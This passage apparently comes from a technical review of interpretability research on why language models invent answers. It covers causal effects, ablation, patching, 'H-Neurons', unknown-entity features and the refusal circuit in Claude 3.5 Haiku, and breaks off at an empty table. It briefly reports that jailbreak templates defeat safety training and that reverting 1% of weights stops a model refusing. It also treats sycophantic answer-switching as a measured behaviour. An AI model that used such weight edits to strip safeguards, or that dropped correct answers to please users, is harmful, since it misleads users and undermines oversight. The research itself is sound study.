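$$\text{TE} = y(x', z(x')) - y(x, z(x)),$$

$$\text{NDE} = y(x', z(x)) - y(x, z(x)),$$

$$\text{NIE} = y(x, z(x')) - y(x, z(x)).$$

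Researchers measure the total effect by changing the input and letting the component change with it. To measure the direct effect, they change the input but hold the component at its old activity. To measure the indirect effect, they keep the input the same and set the component to the activity it would have had on the new input.

Take the octacap question as $x$, the aspirin question as $x'$, and the probability that the model names a company as the outcome. The component is a head that responds to familiar drug names. These numbers are invented:

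| Input | Head's activity taken from | Probability of naming a company |
|---|---|---|
| Octacap | Octacap | 0.60 |
| Aspirin | Aspirin | 0.95 |
| Aspirin | Octacap | 0.70 |
| Octacap | Aspirin | 0.80 |

The total effect is $0.95 - 0.60 = 0.35$, the direct effect is $0.70 - 0.60 = 0.10$, and the indirect effect is $0.80 - 0.60 = 0.20$. Giving the head its aspirin activity would make the model invent a maker for the nonexistent drug 20 percentage points more often.

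The direct and indirect effects add up to only 0.30. The remaining 0.05 appears only when the input and the head change together. If the model is answering about aspirin and the researcher gives the head its octacap activity, the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.70, a change of 0.25. The head's measured effect therefore depends on which run the researcher intervenes on. It is 0.20 in the octacap run and 0.25 in the aspirin run.

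In a study of gender bias by Vig and colleagues, one model given the prompt "The nurse said that" assigned "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. They define effects as proportional changes, so the total effect is $13.1 / 0.14 - 1$, or about 93, which is so large partly because the starting ratio was small. Their alternative measure rescales the two probabilities to sum to 1 and subtracts one from the other. On that measure, the same prompts give a change of about 1.6 out of a possible 2. They found that their conclusions held under either measure, but effect sizes from different studies are hard to compare unless the studies use the same one.

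In GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, intervening on ten heads matched the effect of intervening on all of them. Many heads reduced the effect, and the full set included those, so the match doesn't quite mean that the other 134 did nothing. Vig and colleagues also tested a copy of the model with random weights. On sentences about professions, its total effect was 0.12, compared with 112.28 for the trained model, so the bias came from training, not the architecture. The comparison can't show which part of training produced it.

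Mueller and colleagues define an indirect effect for any replacement value, including zero or an average, so an ablation also measures an indirect effect, relative to the chosen replacement. A related method, path patching, lets the change reach only one later component. It can show whether a head affects the output only through another component or also has a direct effect that the other component strengthens or weakens.

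### One head or two

A component can be sufficient for an error, necessary for it, both or neither. Two toy models show why one experiment can't determine which. Each has two heads, A and B, which are active on the octacap question and inactive on the aspirin question. The first model answers falsely 90% of the time when at least one head is active, and the second does so only when both are. Otherwise, each model answers falsely 10% of the time.

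| Question and intervention | False answers, either head enough | False answers, both heads needed |
|---|---|---|
| Octacap, no change | 90% | 90% |
| Octacap, ablate A | 90% | 10% |
| Octacap, ablate A and B | 10% | 10% |
| Aspirin, no change | 10% | 10% |
| Aspirin, patch in A from octacap | 90% | 10% |
| Aspirin, patch in A and B from octacap | 90% | 90% |

In the first model, ablating A has no effect because B takes its place, so a researcher who used only ablation would conclude that neither head mattered. Patching A into the aspirin run raises false answers by 80 points, which shows that A is sufficient. In the second model, ablating A reduces error by 80 points, so A is necessary, but patching A alone into the aspirin run has no effect.

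Heimersheim and Nanda call these two directions denoising and noising. Denoising copies activity from a run that shows the behaviour into one that doesn't, and tests sufficiency. Noising copies in the opposite direction and tests necessity. The terms are awkward when the behaviour is an error, because the octacap run then counts as the "clean" one. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) applies "sufficient" and "necessary" to the opposite directions, so checking which run supplied the activity is safer than trusting the label.

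Finding a sufficient component can also leave much of the mechanism unexplained. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the pair. In a run on random words, restoring only the neuron's activity produces "Prize", because that activity already reflects the head's work. Restoring only the head fails, because the neuron also needs the word "Peace". Noising identifies the head, the neuron and both words as necessary. In the extreme case, copying the entire output of the model's last layer always restores the original answer but reveals almost nothing about how the model reached it.

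### Later layers that compensate

Real models behave somewhat like the first toy model, but the backup may become active only after the researcher has disabled the original. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ablated single attention layers while language models recalled facts, and found that another layer compensated. Dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network, encourages backups, but the compensation also appeared in models trained without it.

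They found a second form of adjustment, in which late feed-forward layers ordinarily lower the score of the model's most likely next token, counteracting the layers before them.

According to Heimersheim and Nanda, later layers compensated for about 70% of what the ablated component had contributed. At that rate, if a head adds 2 units to the score of a company name, later layers would restore about 1.4 after its ablation, and the researcher would measure a loss of only 0.6, less than a third of the head's contribution. That loss would still be detectable, but the loss from ablating a smaller component might be indistinguishable from noise.

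Ablation alone can't distinguish a weak component from a strong one with a good backup. Researchers can measure what the component adds directly to the output in an ordinary run and compare this with the loss after ablation. A large difference suggests that later layers adjusted. They can also disable the component and its suspected backup together, as in the third row of the toy table, but it is hard to know which components to disable together.

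### Changing many components at once

If the effects of components added up, we could test each component once and sum the results. Vig and colleagues found that the effects of attention heads were nearly additive. The effect of intervening on all heads together differed from the sum of their separate effects by between 0.7% and 11.3%.

Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, used one of the same datasets and found that some pairs of heads in GPT-2 small had a joint effect clearly larger than the sum of their separate effects, while others had a clearly smaller one. Both findings could be true, since positive and negative departures from addition can cancel in a total over all heads. The joint effects of pairs matter more than the total to someone trying to repair a model by changing a handful of components.

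*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) notes that a complete causal account of $n$ components would require $2^n$ runs, because any combination might behave differently from its parts. A researcher could test all 10,296 pairs of attention heads in GPT-2 small one by one, but not the more than 700 trillion sets of ten.

Yan and colleagues avoid the search by allowing partial interventions. Each component gets a number $m$ between 0 and 1, and its activity becomes

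$$\bar{h} = (1 - m)\,f(\bar{g}) + m\,h',$$

where $f(\bar{g})$ is what the component would compute from its current input and $h'$ is its activity on the other prompt. Because $m$ can vary smoothly, an optimiser can adjust all the numbers together, with penalties that keep the set small and push each number towards 0 or 1.

On GPT-2 medium this took 1.56 minutes and did almost as well as a greedy search, which adds the most useful head one at a time and took nearly six hours. It also did better than ranking heads by their separate effects in nearly all of the tests on attention heads. In Llama 3.2 1B, on one dataset, taking more of the individually strongest heads weakened the joint effect, from 0.450 with a tenth of the heads to 0.366 with four tenths. Most of the models tested were small, and the method needs a single measure of behaviour fixed in advance. It also searches for the largest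 change in that measure, so it may select components that the model doesn't ordinarily use together.

Arora and colleagues learn a ranking of components instead of a single set. At each step they pick a random number $k$, let roughly the $k$ highest-ranked components keep their normal activity, and replace the rest with activity from another input. They adjust the ranking so that the model keeps its original answer. Their method led the public leaderboard of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, with an average score of 5.6 compared with 1.95 for the next entry.

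They also applied the method to weights. Returning 1% of the weights of an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to their base-model values was enough to stop the model refusing requests, and it kept its other capabilities. Since this undoes part of the instruction tuning, it comes closer than an ordinary ablation to linking a behaviour with its training. But the result again shows only that the change was sufficient, and restoring a different 1% might have worked as well.

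### Pearl's three rungs

Pearl arranges causal questions on a ladder with three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung does not by itself support a claim on a higher one. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the ladder to models that refuse harmful requests. Its example includes jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a refusal.

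| Rung | Question | What the evidence supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Does activity in this layer predict refusal? | A probe can read refusal from the layer | The layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activity change refusal? | Changing it alters refusal under the conditions tested | This is the refusal mechanism, or it will hold for new jailbreaks |
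| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where the model complied, what change would have made it refuse? | The change would have produced a refusal on this run | The same change works on other inputs |

Ablation, patching and steering are all on the second rung of the causal ladder. Joshi and colleagues place necessity on the third, because it concerns what would have happened on a particular input without the component. They still recommend patching in both directions as a practical step towards testing for necessity. Even when an experiment is on the right rung, it is a further problem to show that no other set of components would do the same job.

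It is less clear how far apart the second and third rungs are in a language model. Joshi and colleagues say that a true counterfactual requires a causal model of everything held fixed, including factors that nobody recorded. Such factors are a serious obstacle in medicine, but when a model's weights and input are known and nothing is random, rerunning the prompt with one activation changed seems to answer the counterfactual question for that prompt. Vig and colleagues regard this as the great advantage of working with networks. Joshi and colleagues list the question of when patching amounts to a counterfactual as an open problem.

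The difficulty is greater when the counterfactual is about a concept. Changing a vector shows exactly what the model would have done if that vector had been different. The same result shows what the model would have done if it had recognised that the drug was unfamiliar, but only if the vector represents that recognition and nothing else.

Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot audit of 186 claims from 50 papers to see how well researchers' wording matches their evidence. They gave each claim one rung for its method and another for its language. For example, a paper that ablated some heads and then described "the circuit" for a task had second-rung evidence and third-rung language. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% used language from a higher rung than their method, with a confidence interval of about 44% to 63%. Most were one rung too high, and 12.4% were two rungs too high. The rate was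 almost the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so the limited space in abstracts doesn't explain the mismatch.

The figure of about half depends heavily on how annotators interpret ordinary words. Language models did the annotation under human oversight, and seven models then repeated it. Their agreement on which rung a claim's language belonged to was 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement, below the 0.6 threshold Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. Individual models found gaps in 34% to 66% of claims. The main annotator, Claude Opus 4.5, found them in 41.9% when it worked from a fixed prompt instead of an interactive session. Treating conventional phrases such as "the circuit" more leniently lowered the main figure to 47.0%.

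The coding rules also ignored hedges, so "may encode" scored the same as "encodes". They placed "encodes" on the third rung, although Joshi and colleagues' checklist for other researchers treats it as a claim of association, which is probably how many scientists use it. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the audit as evidence that the field's findings are untrustworthy. It better supports the conclusion that readers can't tell from the verb what kind of experiment was done.

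### Controls for a component intervention

Suppose that ablating 20 chosen neurons reduces the share of answers that name an invented drug maker from 60% to 40%. Ablating any 20 neurons might cause some of that drop, so we should compare it with the average drop from ablating many random sets of 20 neurons from the same layers with similar average activity. If the random sets reduce the rate to 52% on average, only 12 of the 20 percentage points are specific to the chosen neurons.

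Random sets of components can do surprisingly well. In GPT-2 medium, Yan and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets, each containing a tenth of the attention heads. The best set had an effect of 0.138, about two thirds of the 0.208 from greedy search. Arora and colleagues point out that a random ranking of components scores about 0.25 on the benchmark they used, because the largest sets include nearly the whole model. For patching, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends a similar control in which the researcher copies in unrelated activity.

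The result should also hold under a different ablation method. If setting the neurons to zero reduces inventions but setting them to their average or to values from other questions does not, the reduction probably comes from the unnatural value or from losing something the neurons contribute to every input. Joshi and colleagues' checklist includes varying the ablation method, the random seed and the wording of the prompts.

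Making the model worse can also easily reduce inventions. Suppose the same ablation cuts correct answers about real drugs from 85% to 60%. The neurons may then support answering in general, and the model has moved closer to the Gemma models that gave no information about any medicine. Researchers therefore need to measure accuracy on real drugs, performance on unrelated tasks and the model's ability to predict ordinary text, both when they ablate the chosen neurons and when they ablate the random sets. A useful intervention would reduce inventions much more than a random ablation that does the same harm to the model's other abilities.

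Finally, the questions used to choose the components can't also be used to test them. Someone who picks the best 20 neurons out of many thousands will pick some that looked good by chance on those questions. Testing on new questions of the same kind corrects for this, but it doesn't show that the result extends to other wordings, or from invented medicines to invented birds, because patching results apply only to the kinds of prompt in the experiment. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using narrow variations when searching for components and a wide range of prompts when confirming them. *From Approximation to Emergence* sets a higher standard for a circuit: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect carries over to examples not used in the search.

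## Neurons associated with invented answers

In *H-Neurons*, Gao and colleagues tried to trace invented answers from training to behaviour in six models from the Mistral, Gemma and Llama families. They looked for neurons that contribute more when a model invents an answer, changed the activity of those neurons to see how the model's behaviour changed, and then asked whether the neurons had formed before or after instruction tuning.

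### Finding the neurons

Gao and colleagues took questions from TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions with short answers, and sampled ten answers to each from the model. To exclude questions that the model sometimes got right by luck, they kept 1,000 that it got right all ten times and 1,000 that it got wrong all ten times without declining to answer. GPT-4o then marked the words that stated the answer, because an invented fact usually appears in a name or a date rather than in filler such as "The answer is".

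Next they measured how much each neuron contributed at those words. Neuron $j$ adds the vector $z_j w_j$ to its layer's output $h$, and their measure, CETT, is the length of that vector relative to the length of the whole output at token $t$:

$$\text{CETT}_{j,t} = \frac{\lVert z_{j,t}\, w_j \rVert}{\lVert h_t \rVert}.$$

A neuron with an activation of 0.5 that writes along a vector of length 0.4, in a layer whose output has length 2, gets a CETT of $0.2/2 = 0.1$. The values in a layer may add up to far more than 1, because neurons can write in opposite directions and cancel, so CETT isn't quite a share of the output. CETT also ignores direction, so a neuron that pushes towards a company name and one that pushes equally hard against it get the same value. It covers only what a neuron adds to its own layer, and later layers may make little use of that, although Gao and colleagues describe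 CETT as a measure of causal efficacy.

They averaged each neuron's CETT over the answer tokens, and separately over the remaining tokens. A probe then learned to separate the answer tokens of wrong responses from everything else, including the answer tokens of right responses and the filler in both. This should steer it away from neurons that are active whenever the model states a fact. The probe gives each neuron a weight $\theta_j$ and estimates the probability $p_i$ that example $i$ is a hallucination. With $y_i = 1$ for hallucinated answers and 0 for the rest, it minimises

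$$-\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i) \,\big] + \lambda \sum_j |\theta_j|.$$

The last term, an L1 penalty, grows with the absolute size of the probe's weights and drives most of them to exactly zero. Gao and colleagues kept the neurons with positive weights, typically fewer than 0.1% of the model's neurons, and named them H-Neurons.

The paper's printed equation reverses the labels, giving 1 to faithful answers and 0 to hallucinated ones. This is probably a misprint, since the accompanying text defines hallucinated answers as the positive class and the probe's output as the probability of hallucination. Anyone repeating the study should check the labels in the code, because the sign of a weight decides whether a neuron is an H-Neuron or its opposite.

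Gao and colleagues tested the probe on single responses to questions from TriviaQA and two other collections, NQ-Open (questions from web searches) and BioASQ (biomedical questions). With Gemma 3 4B, the probe's accuracy exceeded the baseline by 14.9 percentage points on TriviaQA, 11.0 on NQ-Open and 15.0 on BioASQ. They also tested the probe on questions about invented things, which are the closest to our octacap question. On these, the probe for Llama 3.1 8B was right only 43.1% of the time, which is worse than chance. The threshold for classifying an answer as hallucinated may be at fault, in which case the neurons could still rank invented answers above sound ones. Even so, the abstract's claim of strong generalisation across diverse scenarios doesn't hold for this model on this kind of question.

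The choice of training questions also limits what we can conclude from the probe. Questions that a model gets right ten times out of ten are likely to be about well-known facts, and those it always gets wrong are likely to be about obscure ones. A neuron that responds to unfamiliar names would therefore predict errors about as well as a neuron that makes the model guess. Gao and colleagues also removed questions that the model declined to answer, so the probe was not trained to distinguish guessing from declining. As a result, the probe alone can't show that the neurons have anything to do with a tendency to guess.

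### Turning the neurons up and down

The evidence for that comes from interventions in which Gao and colleagues scaled the activation of every H-Neuron by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 3. They show that this multiplies each neuron's CETT by roughly $\alpha$, because one neuron is a tiny part of its layer's output. They then measured how often the model complied with its prompt on four benchmarks.

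| Benchmark | What the model receives | What counts as compliance |
|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | A question with a false premise | Answering without correcting the premise |
| FaithEval | A passage containing invented facts, and a question about it | Giving the answer in the passage |
| Sycophancy | "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" after its answer | Replacing a right answer with a wrong one |
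| Jailbreak | One of 390 forbidden questions, in a template meant to defeat safety training | Giving harmful information |

Gao and colleagues report that the neurons promote compliance on all four. They conclude that H-Neurons carry a general tendency towards "over-compliance", which compromises safety as well as truth. On this account, a model names a manufacturer for volor pri octacap for much the same reason that it abandons a correct answer when a user objects.

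The obvious alternative explanation is that tripling the H-Neurons' activations damages the model more generally. If it only weakened the model's recall of facts, the model would miss more false premises, rely more on the passage in its prompt, and abandon correct answers more easily. That would raise compliance on three of the four benchmarks without changing the model's tendency to please the user. Jailbreaks fit this explanation less well, because a confused model should give less usable harmful information, although damage to its safety training in particular could still raise the score.

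The direction of the effect is better evidence for Gao and colleagues' claim. Setting the neurons to 0 and tripling them both move the model away from its normal state, so if these changes only damaged the model, both should push the scores in the same direction. If the neurons carry a tendency to invent answers, it should weaken when they are set to 0 and strengthen when they are amplified. To distinguish this tendency from weaker recall, we would also want to measure factual accuracy and test random sets of neurons as controls at each value of $\alpha$.

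The model's good performance on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed is not independent evidence that suppressing them does little harm, because Gao and colleagues selected the neurons partly on that basis. They chose the strength of the penalty, $\lambda$, which determines how many neurons the probe keeps, by maximising the sum of the probe's accuracy on held-out examples and the model's TriviaQA performance under suppression. This was sensible if the aim was a usable intervention. The small number of neurons is not an independent finding either, because a different $\lambda$ would have given a longer or shorter list.

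The probe also predicts wrong answers to ordinary trivia questions, while the benchmarks used to test the intervention measure compliance with misleading or harmful prompts. The same neurons could contribute to both without over-compliance causing the wrong trivia answers. FalseQA is the most relevant benchmark because its questions have false premises, as the octacap question does. A more direct test would scale the neurons on questions about invented medicines and count invented answers and refusals separately.

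### When the neurons formed

Gao and colleagues then tested whether H-Neurons come from pre-training or from instruction tuning by applying the probe trained on each instruction-tuned model, without retraining it, to its base model. To get answers from the base models, they ended every prompt with "Answer:" and stopped the output at the first line break. They scored the probe by AUROC because tuning shifts the overall level of activity, which would make a fixed threshold unreliable. The probe did better than chance for all six models on all three question sets, and for the Mistral models it scored above 0.86 on TriviaQA.

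They also measured how much tuning had changed each neuron's weights. For the weights through which the neuron reads its input ($W_{\text{up}}$) and those through which it writes its output ($W_{\text{down}}$), they calculated

$$\Delta_j = 1 - \cos\!\big(w_j^{\text{base}},\, w_j^{\text{tuned}}\big),$$

which is 0 if the weights still point in the same direction. After putting the two values on a common scale and averaging them, they ranked all neurons from 0 (changed most) to 1 (changed least). H-Neurons in Mistral Small had an average rank of about 0.97. The averages for the Gemma and Llama models were above 0.58, which is statistically distinguishable from the 0.5 expected of random neurons but, at the lower end, a slight tendency.

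These weights don't fully determine what a neuron does. In the models studied, its activation also depends on the gate weights $W_{\text{gate}}$, which the calculation leaves out. Tuning can also change the neuron's input by altering earlier layers, or the effect of its output by altering later ones. So pre-training might have produced neurons that respond to unfamiliar names, and tuning might then have changed the rest of the network so that these neurons' activity favours a confident answer. Both of Gao and colleagues' findings are consistent with this explanation, because the probe's success on base models is only a correlation and the interventions tested compliance after tuning.

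The evidence supports the view that the neurons' predictive activity began in pre-training. A probe trained after tuning also worked on the base models, which it should not have done if tuning had built the neurons from nothing. The result also suggests that ordinary tuning leaves these neurons largely in place, which is useful to know when planning a repair.

Gao and colleagues also attribute the H-Neurons to next-token prediction, in agreement with the argument by Kalai and colleagues. But everything in a base model arises during pre-training, so knowing that the neurons arose then doesn't tell us which part of pre-training produced them. The cause might be the next-token objective, the scarcity of some facts in the text, or human writers' habit of answering questions more often than admitting ignorance. A different objective applied to the same text might also have produced them. To distinguish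 these explanations, someone would have to train models that differ in only one of these respects and look for the neurons in each. Gao and colleagues did not alter training, so their account of the cause remains a reasonable guess.

### Would another set of neurons have done as well?

A neuron that the L1 probe leaves out may carry nearly the same information as one it keeps, a weakness of the L1 penalty that statisticians have long known about. Suppose two neurons always have the same activity, and the probe needs a total weight of 2 on that activity. It can put all the weight on neuron A, all of it on neuron B, or 1 on each. The L1 penalty is 2 in every case, so it doesn't favor any of them. When the neurons are only nearly identical, chance differences in the training examples determine which one the probe keeps. An L2 penalty, which adds up the squares of the weights, is 4, 4 and 2 for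 the same options, so it leads the probe to divide the weight equally.

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues checked for this in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, using Gemma 3 4B and the related medical model MedGemma 4B. They propose five checks as a minimum standard for claims that a few neurons are responsible for a behaviour: correlation with unselected neurons, stability when the data vary, agreement between L1 and L2 probes, intervention with random neurons as a control, and overlap between datasets and models. The table gives results from the first three for Gemma. Jaccard similarity is the number of neurons two sets share, divided by the number in at least one of them.

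| Check | Cause for concern | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected neurons that correlate above 0.7 with an unselected one | More than about 30% | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| Average Jaccard similarity between five refits on resampled data | Below 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Selected neurons that an L2 probe also ranks highest | Below 50% | 10% | 25% | 0% |

In total, 19 of the 22 neurons had a close correlate outside the set. A Jaccard similarity of 0.47 corresponds to two lists of ten neurons having between six and seven in common, so the probe's choice of neurons depends a good deal on which examples it was trained on. Cavus and colleagues call the thresholds empirical guidelines, and a correlation of 0.7 doesn't make two neurons interchangeable, since each accounts for only about half of the variation in the other. Knowing how many randomly chosen neurons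 have such close correlates would also help. But the three checks support the same conclusion, and we would expect the disagreement with the L2 probe if the L1 probe were picking representatives from larger groups.

The neurons selected for different datasets overlapped a little. TriviaQA and BioASQ had four neurons in common, which would almost never happen by chance among 348,160 candidates. TriviaQA and NQ-Open had one in common, and BioASQ and NQ-Open had none, so no neuron appeared in all three sets. This isn't very surprising, because the NQ-Open set had only four neurons. One neuron, number 4146 in layer 16, appeared in Gemma's sets for both TriviaQA and BioASQ and in MedGemma's set for BioASQ. MedGemma belongs to the same family as Gemma and has the same architecture, so this overlap fits the finding that further training leaves many of these neurons in place.

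Detection itself held up, with sets of four to nine neurons in Gemma giving an AUROC of 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on BioASQ and 0.628 on NQ-Open. Cavus and colleagues say that this exceeds the original results on the first two, but they compare their gaps in AUROC with the original gaps in accuracy, which are on a different scale. They also changed the labels by counting a response that declined to answer as incorrect, so a question that the model declined ten times went into the "hallucinated" group. Their probe may therefore partly detect refusals, which are nearly the opposite of invented answers.

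The intervention result is harder to interpret. Setting nine neurons in Gemma to zero lowered accuracy on 500 TriviaQA questions from 0.496 to 0.472. Doing the same to nine random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 0.482. Cavus and colleagues report a $p$-value below 0.001 and conclude that the effect exceeds the random baseline.

The $p$-value doesn't support that conclusion. It comes from McNemar's test, which compares how many answers changed from right to wrong with how many changed from wrong to right when the chosen neurons were suppressed. A significant result shows that suppression had an effect, but they didn't test whether the chosen neurons matter more than random ones. On Gemma, suppressing the chosen neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 points and suppressing random ones lowered it by 1.4, a difference of 1.0 point, or five questions in 500. In MedGemma on BioASQ, suppressing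 the chosen neurons lowered accuracy from 0.486 to 0.477, while suppressing random ones raised it to 0.504, a change twice as large. Since suppressing random neurons can change accuracy that much, the one-point difference on Gemma is weak evidence that the chosen neurons matter more.

If these neurons lead the model to invent answers, switching them off could make it more honest and still lower its accuracy, because the scoring treats "I don't know" as wrong. For example, a model that replaced ten wrong guesses and two lucky ones with "I don't know" would score two questions lower. The accuracy figures can't show whether the drop came from this or from ordinary damage. Doubling the neurons' activity also lowered accuracy slightly, to 0.490, which looks more like damage. Cavus and colleagues selected every neuron with a non-zero weight, whereas Gao and colleagues took only those with positive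 weights. The set used by Cavus and colleagues could therefore include neurons that are more active on right answers, and suppressing those might well cause errors. They did not test the model's other abilities, and they name this as the most important next step.

### Other attempts at control

Gao and colleagues measured compliance, which left open whether scaling such neurons would change how often a model gets facts wrong. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested this on three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, using questions from six fields, including law, finance and computer code. They selected neurons separately for each field. Setting the neurons' activity to zero changed the rate of wrong answers by 0.19 percentage points, and tripling it changed the rate by 0.06 points. Neither change was statistically significant, and scaling random neurons had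 almost no effect.

Several of these tasks were classification, such as judging whether a piece of code is vulnerable, and a wrong answer there isn't really an invented fact. Vaddi and Vaddi also used a version of CETT that doesn't divide by the length of the layer's output, so they may have found different neurons. Still, if neurons like these can be three times as active without any loss of accuracy, weaker recall is a less likely explanation for the higher compliance that Gao and colleagues saw, and turning the neurons down is less likely to make a model more accurate.

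Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found a similar result for medical questions in *Readable but Not Controllable*. They studied three medical models and Llama 3.1 8B on four question sets, and ranked the neurons of a single layer by how well each one separated right from wrong answers. Probes on the top-ranked neurons did better than probes on random ones only when they used fewer than about 50 neurons. With 500 random neurons from the best layer, AUROC was between 0.763 and 0.859, almost equal to the best scores of 0.767 to 0.863.

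This seems to show that the signal is spread across the whole layer, but part of the signal may come from mixing the question sets. PMC-LLaMA, one of the medical models, got about 71% to 75% of the exam questions wrong but only 7% of the questions in the largest set about research abstracts. A probe could therefore score well on the mixture by detecting the type of question, which almost any few hundred neurons should allow. When Vankadaru and colleagues trained and tested probes within one set of exam questions, AUROC for PMC-LLaMA was only about 0.6. For Llama 3.1 8B it was 0.859 and 0.785 on the two exam sets, so for that model the probe must be detecting more than the type of question.

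In their interventions, steering selected neurons shifted the model's output by 0.012, compared with 0.008 for random neurons. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.0002 to 0.0096, and none of the 16 combinations of model and dataset showed a significant advantage for the selected neurons after correction for multiple tests. Some combinations had fewer than 50 wrong answers in the test set, so the tests could have missed a real effect there. They also steered neurons in only one layer, while the L1 probe in *H-Neurons* selects from all layers, so steering a set of neurons across layers might still work.

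The clearest positive result is about invented references. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct for academic references and looked for neurons associated with errors in each part of a reference, such as the title or the list of authors. Because sparse probes are unstable, they combined L1 and L2 penalties, refitted the probe on 20 random halves of the data, and kept only neurons with positive weights that were selected in more than 60% of the fits. This left 30 to 224 neurons for each part, out of about 1.77 million. When they shuffled the labels, no neuron met these criteria.

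Suppressing the neurons for titles raised the share of correct titles from 76.3% to 82.8%, and suppressing those for authors raised the share of correct author lists from 17.5% to 23.7%. Each condition covered about 100 references, so each gain was roughly six references. Suppressing the neurons for the DOI, a reference's identifying number, changed accuracy by less than one point, and suppressing those for years and venues lowered it. Multiplying the title neurons by 4 cut correct titles to 4.7%, but it also cut correct DOIs from 54.6% to 2.4%, which suggests broad damage more than a specific effect on titles. The results for the DOI neurons were closer to what Chen and colleagues had hoped, since amplifying them reduced correct DOIs to 38.1% without making the rest of the reference less accurate.

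Suppressing random neurons lowered the share of correct titles by more than 16 points, to 59.9%, even though there were no more of them than in the selected sets. Random neurons had almost no effect in the experiments by Vaddi and Vaddi. Something about this model, the task or the control must explain the difference, and until we know what, it is hard to know how much of the chosen neurons' seemingly impressive advantage to believe. Chen and colleagues compared the two kinds of suppression across the five parts of a reference and obtained a $p$-value of 0.062. With only five pairs, a one-sided test could not have given a value below 0.031 even if the advantage were perfectly consistent, so scoring many more references individually would give a much better test.

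## Features that recognise names, and other components tied to errors

Gao and colleagues attribute invented answers to a tendency to comply with the user. Another explanation concerns an earlier step, whether any component inside the model detects that the name in the question is unfamiliar. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for features that respond to familiar or unfamiliar names, then changed those features to see whether the model became more or less likely to answer.

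### Familiar and unfamiliar names

They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and asked two Gemma 2 models for facts about each, such as a film's director. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Some labels are probably wrong, because a model can correctly guess a fact about a name that wasn't in its training data.

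Other researchers had already trained sparse autoencoders on the base versions of these models. For each feature $j$, Ferrando and colleagues measured how often it was active on the last token of unknown names and of known names, and subtracted:

$$s_j = f_j^{\text{unknown}} - f_j^{\text{known}}.$$

A feature active on 90% of unknown films and 10% of known ones would score 0.8 for films (0.9 minus 0.1). To avoid features that work only for films, the researchers ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four kinds of entity and chose the top one. They found a known-name feature in the same way, with the subtraction reversed. The known-name feature is active on "Michael Jordan" and the film title "12 Angry Men", while the unknown-name feature is active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

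They then steered the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions about unknown entities. The model declined to answer some of them without intervention, and almost all of them when they added the unknown-name direction to its activations. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The added vectors were large, about twice as long as the model's own activation vector. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

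A second experiment edited every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none could write along the unknown-name direction. Refusals fell sharply, which is better evidence that the tuned model normally relies on this direction when it declines.

The features also affect how the model retrieves facts. Some later attention heads in Gemma copy information from a name to the position where the answer begins, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-name direction reduced this attention even when the name was known. A steered model may therefore decline to answer partly because it can no longer retrieve the fact, not only because the added direction signals that the name is unknown.

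These features came from the base model but affected refusals in the tuned one. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that tuning repurposed a mechanism the model had developed in pre-training. This is plausible because Gemma 2's developers had included tuning data that encouraged refusals, but the study did not include a version trained without such data. The H-Neurons also seem to have begun in pre-training, and their cause is equally uncertain.

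A model may recognise a name without knowing the fact the user wants. Ferrando and colleagues looked separately for features that predicted errors on questions the model did answer. The best one, in an earlier Gemma model, had an AUROC of 0.732. It was also active on ordinary text about missing information, such as a news report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation.

### The circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

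Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how such features interact in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024. They used attribution graphs, which show how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. To draw these graphs, they built a replacement model in which 30 million features stand in for the original's neurons, and added error terms wherever this model departed from the original. They took the original's attention patterns as given, so the graphs don't show why an attention head attended to a particular word. Finally, they removed the weaker connections and grouped similar features by hand.

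When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku responds with an apology for not finding a sports figure of that name. In the graph, features related to sport push towards naming one, but a group of "can't answer" features pushes harder towards the apology. Features active on almost any chat prompt activate the "can't answer" group, which is why Lindsey and colleagues describe declining as the default. Features for unfamiliar names add to the push. On the same question about Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers inhibit the "can't answer" group, and Haiku answers "Basketball".

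The circuit can go wrong when the model recognises a name but doesn't know the fact it is asked for. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he didn't write. It declined to name one by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who worked on the study. Some of the known-answer features from the Jordan question were weakly active for Karpathy, but none were for Batson.

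| Proposed link | Evidence from the attribution graph | Evidence from intervening on Haiku |
|---|---|---|
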